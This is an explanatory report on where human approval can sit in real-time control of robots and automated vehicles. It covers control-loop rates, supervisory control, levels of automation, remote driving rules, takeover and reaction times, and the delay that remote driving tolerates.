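# Where human approval can sit in the real-time control of robots and vehicles

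## How robots are controlled and what a person can approve

A robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves, and it repeats this cycle, called a control loop, for as long as it runs. An automated vehicle runs the same kind of loop to control its steering, brakes and motor. Some loops take several minutes to repeat, but the fastest loops in a walking robot repeat a thousand times a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each decision.

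Employers, regulators and bystanders still expect a person to be responsible for what these machines do. People therefore have to approve something larger or slower than a single movement, such as a route, a speed limit, the answer to a question or a version of the software. What a person can usefully approve depends on how designers have divided up the machine's control.

### Layers of control and their rates

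Designers divide control into layers because software that can handle many situations tends to run slowly. *Helix*, a February 2025 account by the American company Figure of a controller for humanoid robots, describes models trained on images and text as general but slow, and the policies that turn camera images into movement as fast but narrow. A layered controller combines some of the generality of the first with some of the speed of the second.

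Motor control, the bottom layer, drives each joint towards a target position or force hundreds to thousands of times a second. The layer above generates movement by choosing those targets, at roughly ten to a few hundred commands a second. In current research robots, a learned controller usually does this. It is a trained model that turns sensor readings, and sometimes spoken or written instructions, into movements. Above that, task planning picks the next step, such as opening a dishwasher, every few seconds or minutes. At the top, somebody sets the mission (which building, which deliveries), and the mission commonly stands for hours or longer.

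Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes a control stack of three neural networks. The first handles balance and contact, sending commands to the joint actuators at 1,000 hertz (cycles a second). The second uses the cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to set targets for the entire body at 200 hertz. The third interprets scenes and language and passes down goals; Figure describes it only as slow. Other stacks have similar layers but run at lower rates. *SONIC* (2025), a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, sends motor commands at 500 hertz, reads the operator's input at 100, computes whole-body movement at 50 and plans motion at 10. In *WB-WAM* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a camera-driven model sits on top of SONIC and issues actions at 20 hertz. *NebulaVLA* (2026), a controller for robot arms, is near the low end, with planning at about 10 hertz and action at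 about 20. The motion planner in *ReactiveBFM* (2026) needs to produce only 1.6 plans a second, but the controller beneath it must run at 50 hertz.

A learned controller sends commands more often than it observes its surroundings. Many of these models compute a batch of movements, called a "chunk", which the robot then works through. *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, computes 50 steps at a time and replans after 15 or 25 of them, or every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 hertz. In *CLIFT* (2026), a humanoid running Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model carries out 1.6 seconds of motion before it plans again. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of such models in simulation, distinguishes the "two clocks". One arm controller consumes a command every 50 milliseconds, but its network runs only once per eight commands, every 400 milliseconds. In one replayed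 example, the gripper travelled 4.8 centimetres in that interval. At a quarter of the command rate, the same eight commands took 1.6 seconds and moved the gripper 17.4 centimetres without a new observation.

The higher levels of control run at closer to human pace. π0.7 follows short written instructions for each subtask, which come from either a learned language model or a human supervisor who coaches the robot through the job. An instruction can include a picture of the desired next state, which the software redraws whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, describes a planning model that sequences the steps of a task and calls the faster controllers as tools. Decisions are still frequent at this level, though. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) reports task sequences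 that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

### Why nobody can approve each command

A machine that receives 50 commands a second receives 180,000 in an hour. A person who spent one second on each would need 50 hours to approve them all. The number of commands falls steeply towards the top of the control stack, as the following figures show. They are calculated from the published rates and assume that the machine works without a pause.

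| What a person would approve | Time between decisions | Decisions in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator commands, Helix 02 | 0.001 s | 3,600,000 |
| Whole-body joint targets, Helix 02 | 0.005 s | 720,000 |
| Movement commands, π0.7 on most of its robots | 0.02 s | 180,000 |
| Chunks of 25 movements, π0.7 | 0.5 s | 7,200 |
| Chunks of movement, CLIFT | 1.6 s | 2,250 |
| Single actions in a kitchen task, Helix 02 | about 4 s | about 900 |
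| The whole kitchen task, Helix 02 | 4 min | 15 |

The kitchen task is Figure's own demonstration, in which a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes through 61 actions. At the stated rates, carrying out those actions took 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 rounds of actuator commands.

Even if the robot were slowed down, a person could not meaningfully approve its individual commands at this level. Each action in the system that Qin and colleagues built is a list of 72 numbers: 29 joint positions for the body, 40 for the two hands and three for the tilt and turning of the trunk. Someone could study one such list for hours and still not know whether the robot was about to set down a cup or drop it. Vetoing a command while the robot is balancing might also well topple it instead of stopping it. In one SONIC trial, for example, the robot stood on one leg and pressed the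 pedal of a waste bin with its other foot to open it.

Software can check every command if a person has chosen in advance the constraints it should enforce. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, a 2026 paper, tested three methods that keep a robot's motion within set constraints. With more than 300 constraints, each method ran on a desktop computer at a rate of at least 1,000 hertz, or 20 times the rate of the policy it corrected.

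### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Ferrell worked out the general form of this division of labour in the 1960s while studying remotely operated manipulators, where signal delay disrupts direct control. In 1967 they proposed supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits and watches while a computer near the machine closes the fast control loop. Sheridan recounted in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that this arrangement got round the delay and also helped where there was none, because a robot hand about to hit something or lose its grip needs a quicker reaction than a distant operator can supply. Because of this second benefit, the idea also applies to a robot in the same room as its supervisor.

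*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer senses the results of its own actions and corrects them, with only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor. In the broad sense, it may only translate a command into detailed movements, or raw data into a readable display, without responding to what happens. The supervisor sees everything through the computer and may be unable to tell which kind of control is in use. This matters for approval because a machine that cannot respond will perform the movements in the preview even if conditions have changed, while one that can respond will depart from the preview when conditions differ from those it assumed. In the second case, the person is approving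 how the machine reacts rather than a fixed set of movements.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and when to shut it down.
2. Teach: put the plan into the computer. The 1984 report has "instruct" here; "teach" is Sheridan's later word.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the loop to stop a task, start another or deal with a fault.
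5. Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

These roles run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a short inner loop, interventions lead back to new instructions at intermediate intervals, and learning feeds into planning only over long ones. A person who gives approval while planning or teaching does so before the machine moves, when there is the most time to decide, but the approval has to cover circumstances nobody has seen yet. While monitoring or intervening, the person can see the circumstances but may have hardly any time to approve anything.

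Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a good system would give a supervisor the information needed for a decision and no more, draw attention to failures, and show the likely results of the alternatives. They also warned that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. In one study they cite, fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm even though the available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. An operator who misjudges a system in this way could sincerely approve its actions without good reason.

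### Levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about undersea robots, ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. In a later and widely used wording the scale runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
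5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Level 5 is approval in the ordinary sense. Level 6 looks similar on a screen, but silence counts as consent rather than refusal, even if the supervisor is distracted or still reading. Official guidance came to include scales of this kind. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists levels from high to low.

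Real systems mix levels of automation, whereas a single ladder suggests that a machine has one level and that every gain in automation removes an equal amount of human control. Sheridan and Hennessy had already pointed to nuclear power plants, where electronics trigger the emergency systems in extreme conditions and operators manage less threatening failures themselves. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the ladder by splitting a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level. Suppose a driverless car stops behind a parked lorry. Without help, its cameras record the scene and its software classifies the lorry as stationary. A remote operator decides that the car may go round, and the car steers itself past. Automation is high for three of the functions and low for the decision.

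Describing the scene this way also shows, as the single ladder does not, that the person's decision depends on how the machine has sensed and classified its surroundings. If the software has missed a cyclist beside the lorry and the video does not show one, human control over the decision is of little use.

### Remote driving and remote assistance in law

California's regulations distinguish between steering a vehicle and advising it. The 2026 definitions in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describe the "dynamic driving task" as the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to objects and planning manoeuvres. The task excludes strategic matters such as scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints. This divides the control stack roughly between task planning and mission setting.

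A remote driver is a person outside the driver's seat who performs some or all of that task in real time, for example by pressing the brake. A remote assistant is also outside the driver's seat but does not drive. The assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, for example by telling it that a road is closed. The assistant can also supply revised goals or tasks, and can alert the system that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. Some cases are harder to classify, such as someone who marks a path round the parked lorry. That person is choosing waypoints, which the definition treats as strategic, but is also doing something close to planning a manoeuvre, which it counts as driving.

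The operational design domain is the set of conditions an automated driving system is designed for, such as weather, time of day and types of road or traffic. The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that the vehicle can enter when it cannot or should not continue the trip. A stopped car can wait for a person's answer more easily than a robot balancing on one leg can, but stopping in a live traffic lane carries its own risk.

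### From human control to a test of approval

None of these definitions settles whether the person involved exercises any judgment. The fullest attempt to say what that would take came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. In the paper's fuller version of this condition, that person understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

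*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the account to cars, explains that tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. Tracking doesn't require a person to operate the machine directly, so a car that brakes for a child when nobody has touched a pedal can satisfy it. Tracing can fail even when a safety driver's hands are on the wheel, if the driver has stopped paying attention.

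On this view, a person's presence in the loop is little evidence of meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of someone whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. This person causes the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to influence it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that people can also have too little time, or be biased by how a display presents information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, from October 2025, likewise argues that including a person in the process does not guarantee control if the system runs far faster than people can follow.

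Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, including its designers. Approval is a single act by a particular person, and judging it takes something narrower. The shortcomings just described suggest four questions, which serve as this report's working test:

1. Does the person have enough time to consider the matter before the machine acts?
2. Does the person have the facts that decide it?
3. Can the person foresee what will follow from a yes and from a no?
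4. Can the person refuse, and does the refusal change what the machine does?

The first two questions come from the reflex button. The third rests on the requirement that a controller understand what the system can really do, and on Sheridan and Hennessy's view that predicting the consequences of an action is fundamental to control. The fourth is needed because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters. An approval has to pass all four, because doing better on one doesn't make up for failing another. For example, an extra minute doesn't help someone who is looking at the wrong camera. The time needed depends on the task, since a person takes longer to take over a vehicle than to react to a light. Passing the test shows only that the person had a chance to use judgment, and they may still have judged badly.

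A simple system can meet the test. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a lift operator who sees a passenger hurrying towards the closing doors and presses "door open". The operator has a second or two to act, can see the passenger and knows what the button does, and pressing it reopens the doors.

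## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

The first question in the test is whether the person has enough time. A designer can answer it with a short calculation before building a control room or training operators. If the answer is no, better screens and more conscientious operators will not change it.

### The time budget

The calculation compares two durations:

*Time available* = (distance to the hazard − stopping distance) ÷ speed

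*Time needed* = sensing + transmission to the person + noticing + understanding + deciding + transmission back + actuation

The calculation subtracts the stopping distance first because once the machine is closer to the hazard than that, no order to brake can prevent a collision. Sensing is the time a camera or other sensor takes to register the hazard. Actuation is the time between a command's arrival and its effect on the brakes or motors. For someone sitting in the vehicle, both transmission times are zero. This simple calculation assumes that the hazard stays still and that the machine keeps a constant speed until it brakes.

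A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration). If a hazard first comes into view 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 13.9 metres, which it covers in 1.0 second. Suppose a remote person has to give the order to brake and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Sensing, transmission in both directions and actuation add 0.3 seconds, so the time needed is 1.8 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds more than is available. The car travels 25 metres before the brakes come on, and it hits the hazard at just over 41 km/h.

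A faster network would not solve this problem, because the person's reaction alone takes longer than the time available, though it would make remote steering easier. Seeing further or driving more slowly would help. With a view of 41 metres, the same person could just stop the car in time. A considered decision that took 5 seconds, including network delay, would require seeing the hazard at about 86 metres. If the view stayed at 30 metres, the car would have to slow to about 40 km/h for the 1.8-second reaction and to about 20 km/h for the 5-second decision. On a slippery surface that halved the braking, the car would need 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which is more than the 30 metres in view, so the person would have no time to react.

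Robot arms move more slowly than cars but work much closer to people. If an arm moving at 1 metre a second can stop within 0.1 metres and a hand is 0.4 metres away, the arm must start braking within 0.3 seconds, or sooner if the hand is moving towards it. Slowing the arm to a quarter of that speed, with the same braking, would increase the time to about 1.6 seconds.

### Braking for a sudden hazard

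The 1.5 seconds in the car example is a common figure for drivers who already have control of the car. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) restates the typical values from Green's much-cited 2000 review. A driver who fully anticipates an event brakes in 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. Braking takes 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly crossing the car's path. Green identified expectation as the main influence on these times.

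Other work gives similar figures. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports four sets of experiments in which drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object. Road designers start from such results to calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see, adding the distance a car covers while the driver reacts to the distance it needs for braking. A simulator report from TRL, a British transport research organisation, quotes an estimate that 85 to 95 per cent of drivers respond within about 1.5 seconds, and that the minimum is about 0.75 seconds even in straightforward situations.

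These times are for a single, well-practised response by someone who is already driving, but even the fastest is more than twice the 0.3 seconds available with the robot arm. On the estimate that TRL quotes, between one in twenty and one in seven drivers would not respond in time if a design allowed exactly 1.5 seconds.

### Taking over from the machine

A person who has handed the driving to an automated system needs more time to respond. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may read or watch a film but must resume control when the system signals. Researchers call the warning time the "time budget" and usually measure it to the moment the car would collide at its present speed. This gives a longer time than the calculation above, which counts only to the last moment at which braking still works. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025),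 for example, a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h signalled the driver to take over 7 seconds before a collision. If the car could brake at 6 m/s², a driver who meant to stop would have to begin braking within 4.7 seconds. A driver who meant to steer round the obstacle could begin later, but would also have to know whether the next lane was free.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on takeover time, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that spread reflects how the experiments were designed. The longest average, for example, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds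 when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to drivers' motivation to respond quickly, as distinct from their ability to do so, because people who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while having already been through one takeover in the experiment shortened it by 1.00 second. The published averages may therefore be optimistic, because most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, whereas an ordinary driver's last takeover request may have come months earlier. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions depend on the slowest responses rather than the mean, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

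In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a three-lane motorway. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked them to resume control or told them that automation was available, and they were told to comply only when they felt safe. According to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), the median time to resume control was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds, and the slowest driver was not reading. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.8 seconds.

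These drivers might well have responded faster in an emergency, but 25.8 seconds shows how long a willing person may take when a request does not seem urgent. The researchers advised designing for the range of times, not just the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and proposes that a system should predict how long a particular driver will need and then add a buffer. It compares the time budgets recommended in earlier experiments with the takeover times in those experiments. The average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets allowed a further 6.00 seconds. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use 7 seconds, which Liang and colleagues consider potentially inadequate because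 drivers given that long had a poor grasp of the situation around them. They also found that a driver may take a very early request for a false alarm.

Takeover times from real roads can look much shorter than this. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Eriksson's thesis cites a Google figure of 0.84 seconds, but Google's drivers were professional testers. The speed of alert specialists is poor evidence of how quickly a car owner would respond in the middle of a game, or how quickly anyone would respond once their attention had faded after hours of watching.

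### Regaining an understanding of the scene

Takeover time ends when the person uses the controls. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over a simulated car by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A person can press a button without knowing what is in the next lane. That knowledge is part of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and predicting what it will do next.

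Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured both stages. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a motorway simulator. The most distracted group played Tetris on a tablet until the car, travelling at 120 km/h, signalled them to take over. The table shows how long it took for 90 per cent of that group to reach each step, and how far the car would travel in that time at constant speed.

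| Step | Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

Some drivers were therefore in charge of the car for several seconds before they had checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that a takeover period must be longer than eight seconds for at least 90 per cent of drivers to react correctly. However, those drivers took about eight seconds to switch the system off, well short of the 12 to 15 seconds they took to look around. Some had still not taken over after 10 seconds, when the car stopped itself.

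A glance at a mirror is only an indirect sign of understanding, and other results from the same experiment suggest the opposite. When a critical event followed the request, drivers coming out of automation braked no later than people who had been driving all along, and they kept similar distances from the car in front. The strongly distracted drivers also drove somewhat more slowly after taking over, possibly to compensate for what they did not yet know.

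*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured understanding more directly. In this laboratory study, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own. Their placement of the cars improved with clip length until it levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. A person who knows where the other cars are but not how fast they are going cannot foresee the result of a lane change, so an approval given at that point fails the third question of the test.

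Drivers also need time to spot hidden dangers. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) gave drivers 4 to 12 seconds' notice before they reached a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. According to Lu and colleagues' account of the study, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot the danger as reliably as they did when driving the car themselves. Lu and colleagues also cite simulator work suggesting that steering and speed may take 20 or even 40 seconds to settle completely after a takeover.

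*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) tested whether drivers need a complete picture to do the right thing. The 32 participants watched clips, some with a stationary car added, and said whether they would swerve left, swerve right, brake or leave the automation in charge. After one second of viewing, their decisions were poor. They seemed to keep their eyes on the hazard, as only 10 per cent were looking at the rear-view mirror when the clip ended, against 48 per cent when there was no hazard. With 3 to 9 seconds, they were right about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 per cent of the time when there was one. Extra seconds did little to improve the second figure, probably because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only near the end of each clip.

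The objection is partly right. Of the people who correctly chose to swerve right, 31 per cent did not afterwards place a car in the left lane, although one was there. They may have seen it and forgotten it, since the method relies on memory. Either way, a few seconds are often enough for a person to pick a sensible emergency manoeuvre, but they are a weak basis for approval, which requires the person to know the facts the decision depends on. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of decisions in the hazard clips were wrong, even though the participants were already watching the screen, had only four options and did not have to steer.

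### Stopping the machine to make time

Remote operators have all of these tasks and must also connect to a vehicle they may not have been watching. The usual solution is to stop the vehicle first. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, describes a procedure in which the vehicle notifies the operator while already heading for its minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. The operator connects and assesses the situation before taking over.

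Once a vehicle has stopped in a safe place, the calculation no longer sets a deadline, and the operator can take a minute to look around before approving what it does next. By then, the software has already made the urgent decisions without a person's approval. It had to detect that it needed help, choose where to stop and avoid hitting anything on the way.

Where a machine carries on unless a person vetoes its plan, the deadline remains: the refusal must arrive before the time available runs out.

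The table below shows which decisions a person can still make in the time available. The boundaries are approximate. Someone who is distracted, tired or new to the task may need the time in the next row down.

| Time available | Example | Decisions a person can still make | What people have to settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | A hand 0.4 m from a robot arm moving at 1 m/s | None that involves judgment; at best, a reflex to a signal the person expects | When and how the machine stops itself, and how fast it may move near people |
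| 1 to 10 seconds | An obstacle that comes into view 86 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h | An attentive person can brake, press a stop button or choose between a few obvious manoeuvres; a distracted person may reach the controls without understanding the scene | What the machine does if nobody responds |
| 10 seconds to minutes | A driverless car waiting behind a parked lorry | Look around, answer a specific question, approve a way past or take over the driving | When the machine must stop and ask, and what it shows the person |
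| Hours or more | Tomorrow's delivery route, a new speed limit or a software update | Study the proposal, test it, consult other people and refuse it before the machine acts | Who has the authority to approve, and which changes require a new approval |

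## How much delay remote control can tolerate

A remote driver makes each of the vehicle's movements, so nobody has to approve them separately. The driver relies on a communication link, which adds a delay that has a fairly small effect on stopping for sudden hazards. At 50 km/h, a total network delay of 0.2 seconds adds only 2.8 metres to the roughly 37 metres the car already travels while the driver reacts and the car brakes. Steering is more sensitive to delay, because a driver corrects the car's position continuously and judges each correction by the result of the one before.

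### Why delay makes a driver overcorrect

Suppose a car has drifted half a metre to the left of its lane's centre. The remote driver steers right, and the car moves back at 1 metre a second. The driver straightens up when the video shows the car at the centre, but if the video and commands together are 0.3 seconds late, the car is 0.3 metres too far to the right when the command takes effect. The driver then steers left, again too late, and the car starts to weave.

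The simplest model of this is a single equation:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the car's distance from its intended path, and x′ is the rate at which that distance changes. The delay τ is the age of the information each correction is based on, and k is the strength of the correction. If k is 1 per second, a driver who sees an error of 1 metre moves the car back towards the path at 1 metre per second.

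The weaving grows if kτ exceeds π/2. At exactly that limit, the car swings from side to side indefinitely in a sine wave of frequency ω, which satisfies the equation only if ωτ = π/2 and k = ω. Below the limit, the swings die away. To avoid weaving altogether, the error has to shrink steadily, as e^(−λt) does for positive λ. Substituting that into the equation gives k = λe^(−λτ), which is at most 1/(eτ). The driver therefore avoids overshooting only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

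| Total delay τ | Limit for k without weaving, 1/(eτ) | Limit for k before weaving grows, π/(2τ) | Time for one full weave at the upper limit, 4τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3.7 per second | 15.7 per second | 0.4 s |
| 0.3 s | 1.2 per second | 5.2 per second | 1.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 per second | 3.1 per second | 2.0 s |
| 1.0 s | 0.4 per second | 1.6 per second | 4.0 s |

At a delay of 0.3 seconds, a driver who sees the car half a metre off course can start to bring it back at up to about 0.6 metres a second without overshooting. If the driver corrects faster than that, but not so fast that the car never settles, it swings from side to side a few times before settling. The swings may not matter on a wide, empty road, but they do matter when the car is beside a cyclist.

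The delay in the model covers the entire loop. *The effects of latency on teleoperated driving maneuvers* (Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) lists its sources as the handling and transmission of data, lost data packets, the operator's processing time and the time the vehicle takes to respond. If the person and the vehicle already account for 0.3 seconds, a network that adds another 0.3 seconds halves both limits. The model explains why a longer delay calls for gentler corrections, but it cannot predict how much delay a particular person will manage, because it leaves out drivers' ability to look ahead and anticipate.

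### Speed, bends and waiting

The same delay does more harm at higher speed. A car pointing slightly away from its lane drifts sideways twice as fast when it travels twice as fast, so the same turn of the wheel corrects the drift more strongly. Ji and colleagues modelled a simplified car steered by software and found that speed and delay affect stability only through their product, divided by the distance between the car's axles. A simulated car travelling at 2.73 metres a second with a total delay of 0.4 seconds traced the same path as one at 5.46 metres a second with a delay of 0.2 seconds. They conclude that if the delay doubles, halving the speed keeps the steering about as stable as before. By that rule, a total delay of 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h is equivalent to 0.15 seconds at 100 km/h or 1.5 seconds at 10 km/h.

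Tight bends reduce the tolerance further. Ji and colleagues simulated a car crossing a car park at up to 4 metres a second with a total delay of 0.341 seconds. The car parked neatly when the tightest bend in its path had a radius of 80 metres. With the same steering settings and a bend of 8 metres radius, it crossed the lines of the parking space.

Control can also break down within a narrow range of delays. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, tested a camera-based lane-keeping program in 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h. The car completed every route with 150 milliseconds of one-way video delay, but fewer than half with 225 milliseconds. Delaying the commands as well worsened performance further. These figures are not limits for human drivers, because the program could not compensate for delay, whereas a person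 can slow down or steer less sharply.

Operators can also adapt to delay by giving up continuous control. In 1965, William Ferrell described how operators of a remote manipulator, working with delays of roughly one to three seconds, made a short movement without feedback, waited for the full delay to see where the hand had ended up, and then made the next movement. This move-and-wait behaviour prevents the instability because the person never corrects an error that an earlier command is already correcting.

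Waiting for feedback after each movement adds 20 seconds to a task of ten movements if the round-trip delay is 2 seconds. The method works only if nothing important changes during each wait, which is a fair assumption for a manipulator handling a block on a table. A remote driver can use it in a car park by stopping after every short movement, but not in moving traffic.

### How people drive with a delay

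The limit most often quoted for remote driving, 300 milliseconds, goes back to a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, which had 28 participants and used fixed delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving, but 300 milliseconds clearly did in complex tasks such as steering between pylons, though people often coped with it in simpler or slower tasks. The 2019 study included no fixed delays between 150 and 300 milliseconds or above 300, so it cannot show exactly where driving starts to suffer or becomes impossible.

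*Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of delays. Its 20 participants drove a simulated car through a double lane change marked with cones. Each person drove the course five times at each of seven delays between 0 and 900 milliseconds, for 700 runs in all. The researchers added the delay to the driver's steering, accelerator and brake commands.

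Lim and colleagues put the threshold at 300 milliseconds, but their statistics suggest a higher one for staying on course. With 400 milliseconds added, the tracking error did not differ significantly from that with no added delay. It was about 60 per cent larger with 500 milliseconds and nearly four times as large with 900, and both differences were significant. The lower figure still makes sense as a precaution, because in a set of example drives the car hit the cones once at 300 milliseconds and eight times at 400.

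The drivers took longer to finish as the added delay rose to about 300 milliseconds, but at 900 milliseconds they finished in roughly half the time they took at 300. Lim and colleagues think that these drivers had given up trying to stay between the cones and just wanted to reach the end. Driving experience made little difference at that delay, although only four participants had been driving for more than ten years. People on a real road would have better reasons to stop, but the result suggests that an operator can keep steering after losing control of the vehicle.

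Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people in a simulator that already had a total delay of about 413 milliseconds. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds, for totals of roughly 500 or 700, and also varied the video quality. The participants could still drive, so a total of 300 milliseconds is not an absolute limit. They drove slowly, at around 23 km/h, and the longer delay did not significantly change their speed. It made them reverse the direction of the steering wheel more often, as the delay model would lead one to expect.

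Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 milliseconds of delay added as with 100. However, crashes were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 30 per cent to a more than sevenfold increase. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also report that delay raised heart rates, and suggest monitoring operators' hearts to detect overload early. Their heart data are hard to reconcile, because the interval between heartbeats also lengthened in their analysis, and it should shorten when the heart beats faster.

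Drivers may not realise there is a delay. Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, compared three simulator experiments with a total of 114 participants and a fourth in which 18 people remotely drove a real vehicle on a test track. Total delays in the simulators ranged from 74 to 289 milliseconds. The researchers told only 26 of the simulator drivers about the delays. Of the other 88, three mentioned a delay, and two of those were competitive e-racers. Other drivers attributed any change to tiredness, practice, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. In two of the experiments, people felt they had less control at 289 milliseconds, although their recorded driving hardly differed.

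The real vehicle had total round-trip delays of 155, 295 or 495 milliseconds. At the longest delay, most people noticed a change and their attitudes became more negative, but some blamed the wind at the test track. Drivers who misread a delay like this cannot foresee when their next command will take effect. They may drive well for a while and still fail the third question of the test.

### Why the thresholds disagree

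Jernberg and Andersson found that earlier studies give very different limits for delay, though the figures do not all refer to the same kind of delay. Some studies report that delays above 170 milliseconds are harmful, and others that delays up to 250 milliseconds are tolerable. Skilled operators may manage with 300 milliseconds, and 500 may be acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving seems impossible above 700 milliseconds.

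Figures for added delay exclude the delay the equipment already had. The 300 milliseconds that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added brought their total to about 700, while the 289 milliseconds in the Swedish simulators was the total. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also describe their 413 milliseconds as glass-to-glass latency, which is the time from light entering the vehicle's camera to the image appearing on the operator's screen. But they measured from a steering input to its visible result, so their figure includes the time the command took to reach the vehicle.

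Speed explains another part of the disagreement. The figure of 170 milliseconds comes from a 1988 simulator study, which Lim and colleagues cite as evidence that delay does more harm when people drive faster. Under the rule Ji and colleagues propose, a total delay of 700 milliseconds at 23 km/h is equivalent to about 320 milliseconds at 50 km/h. Participants in the 2026 experiment may therefore have coped largely because they drove slowly.

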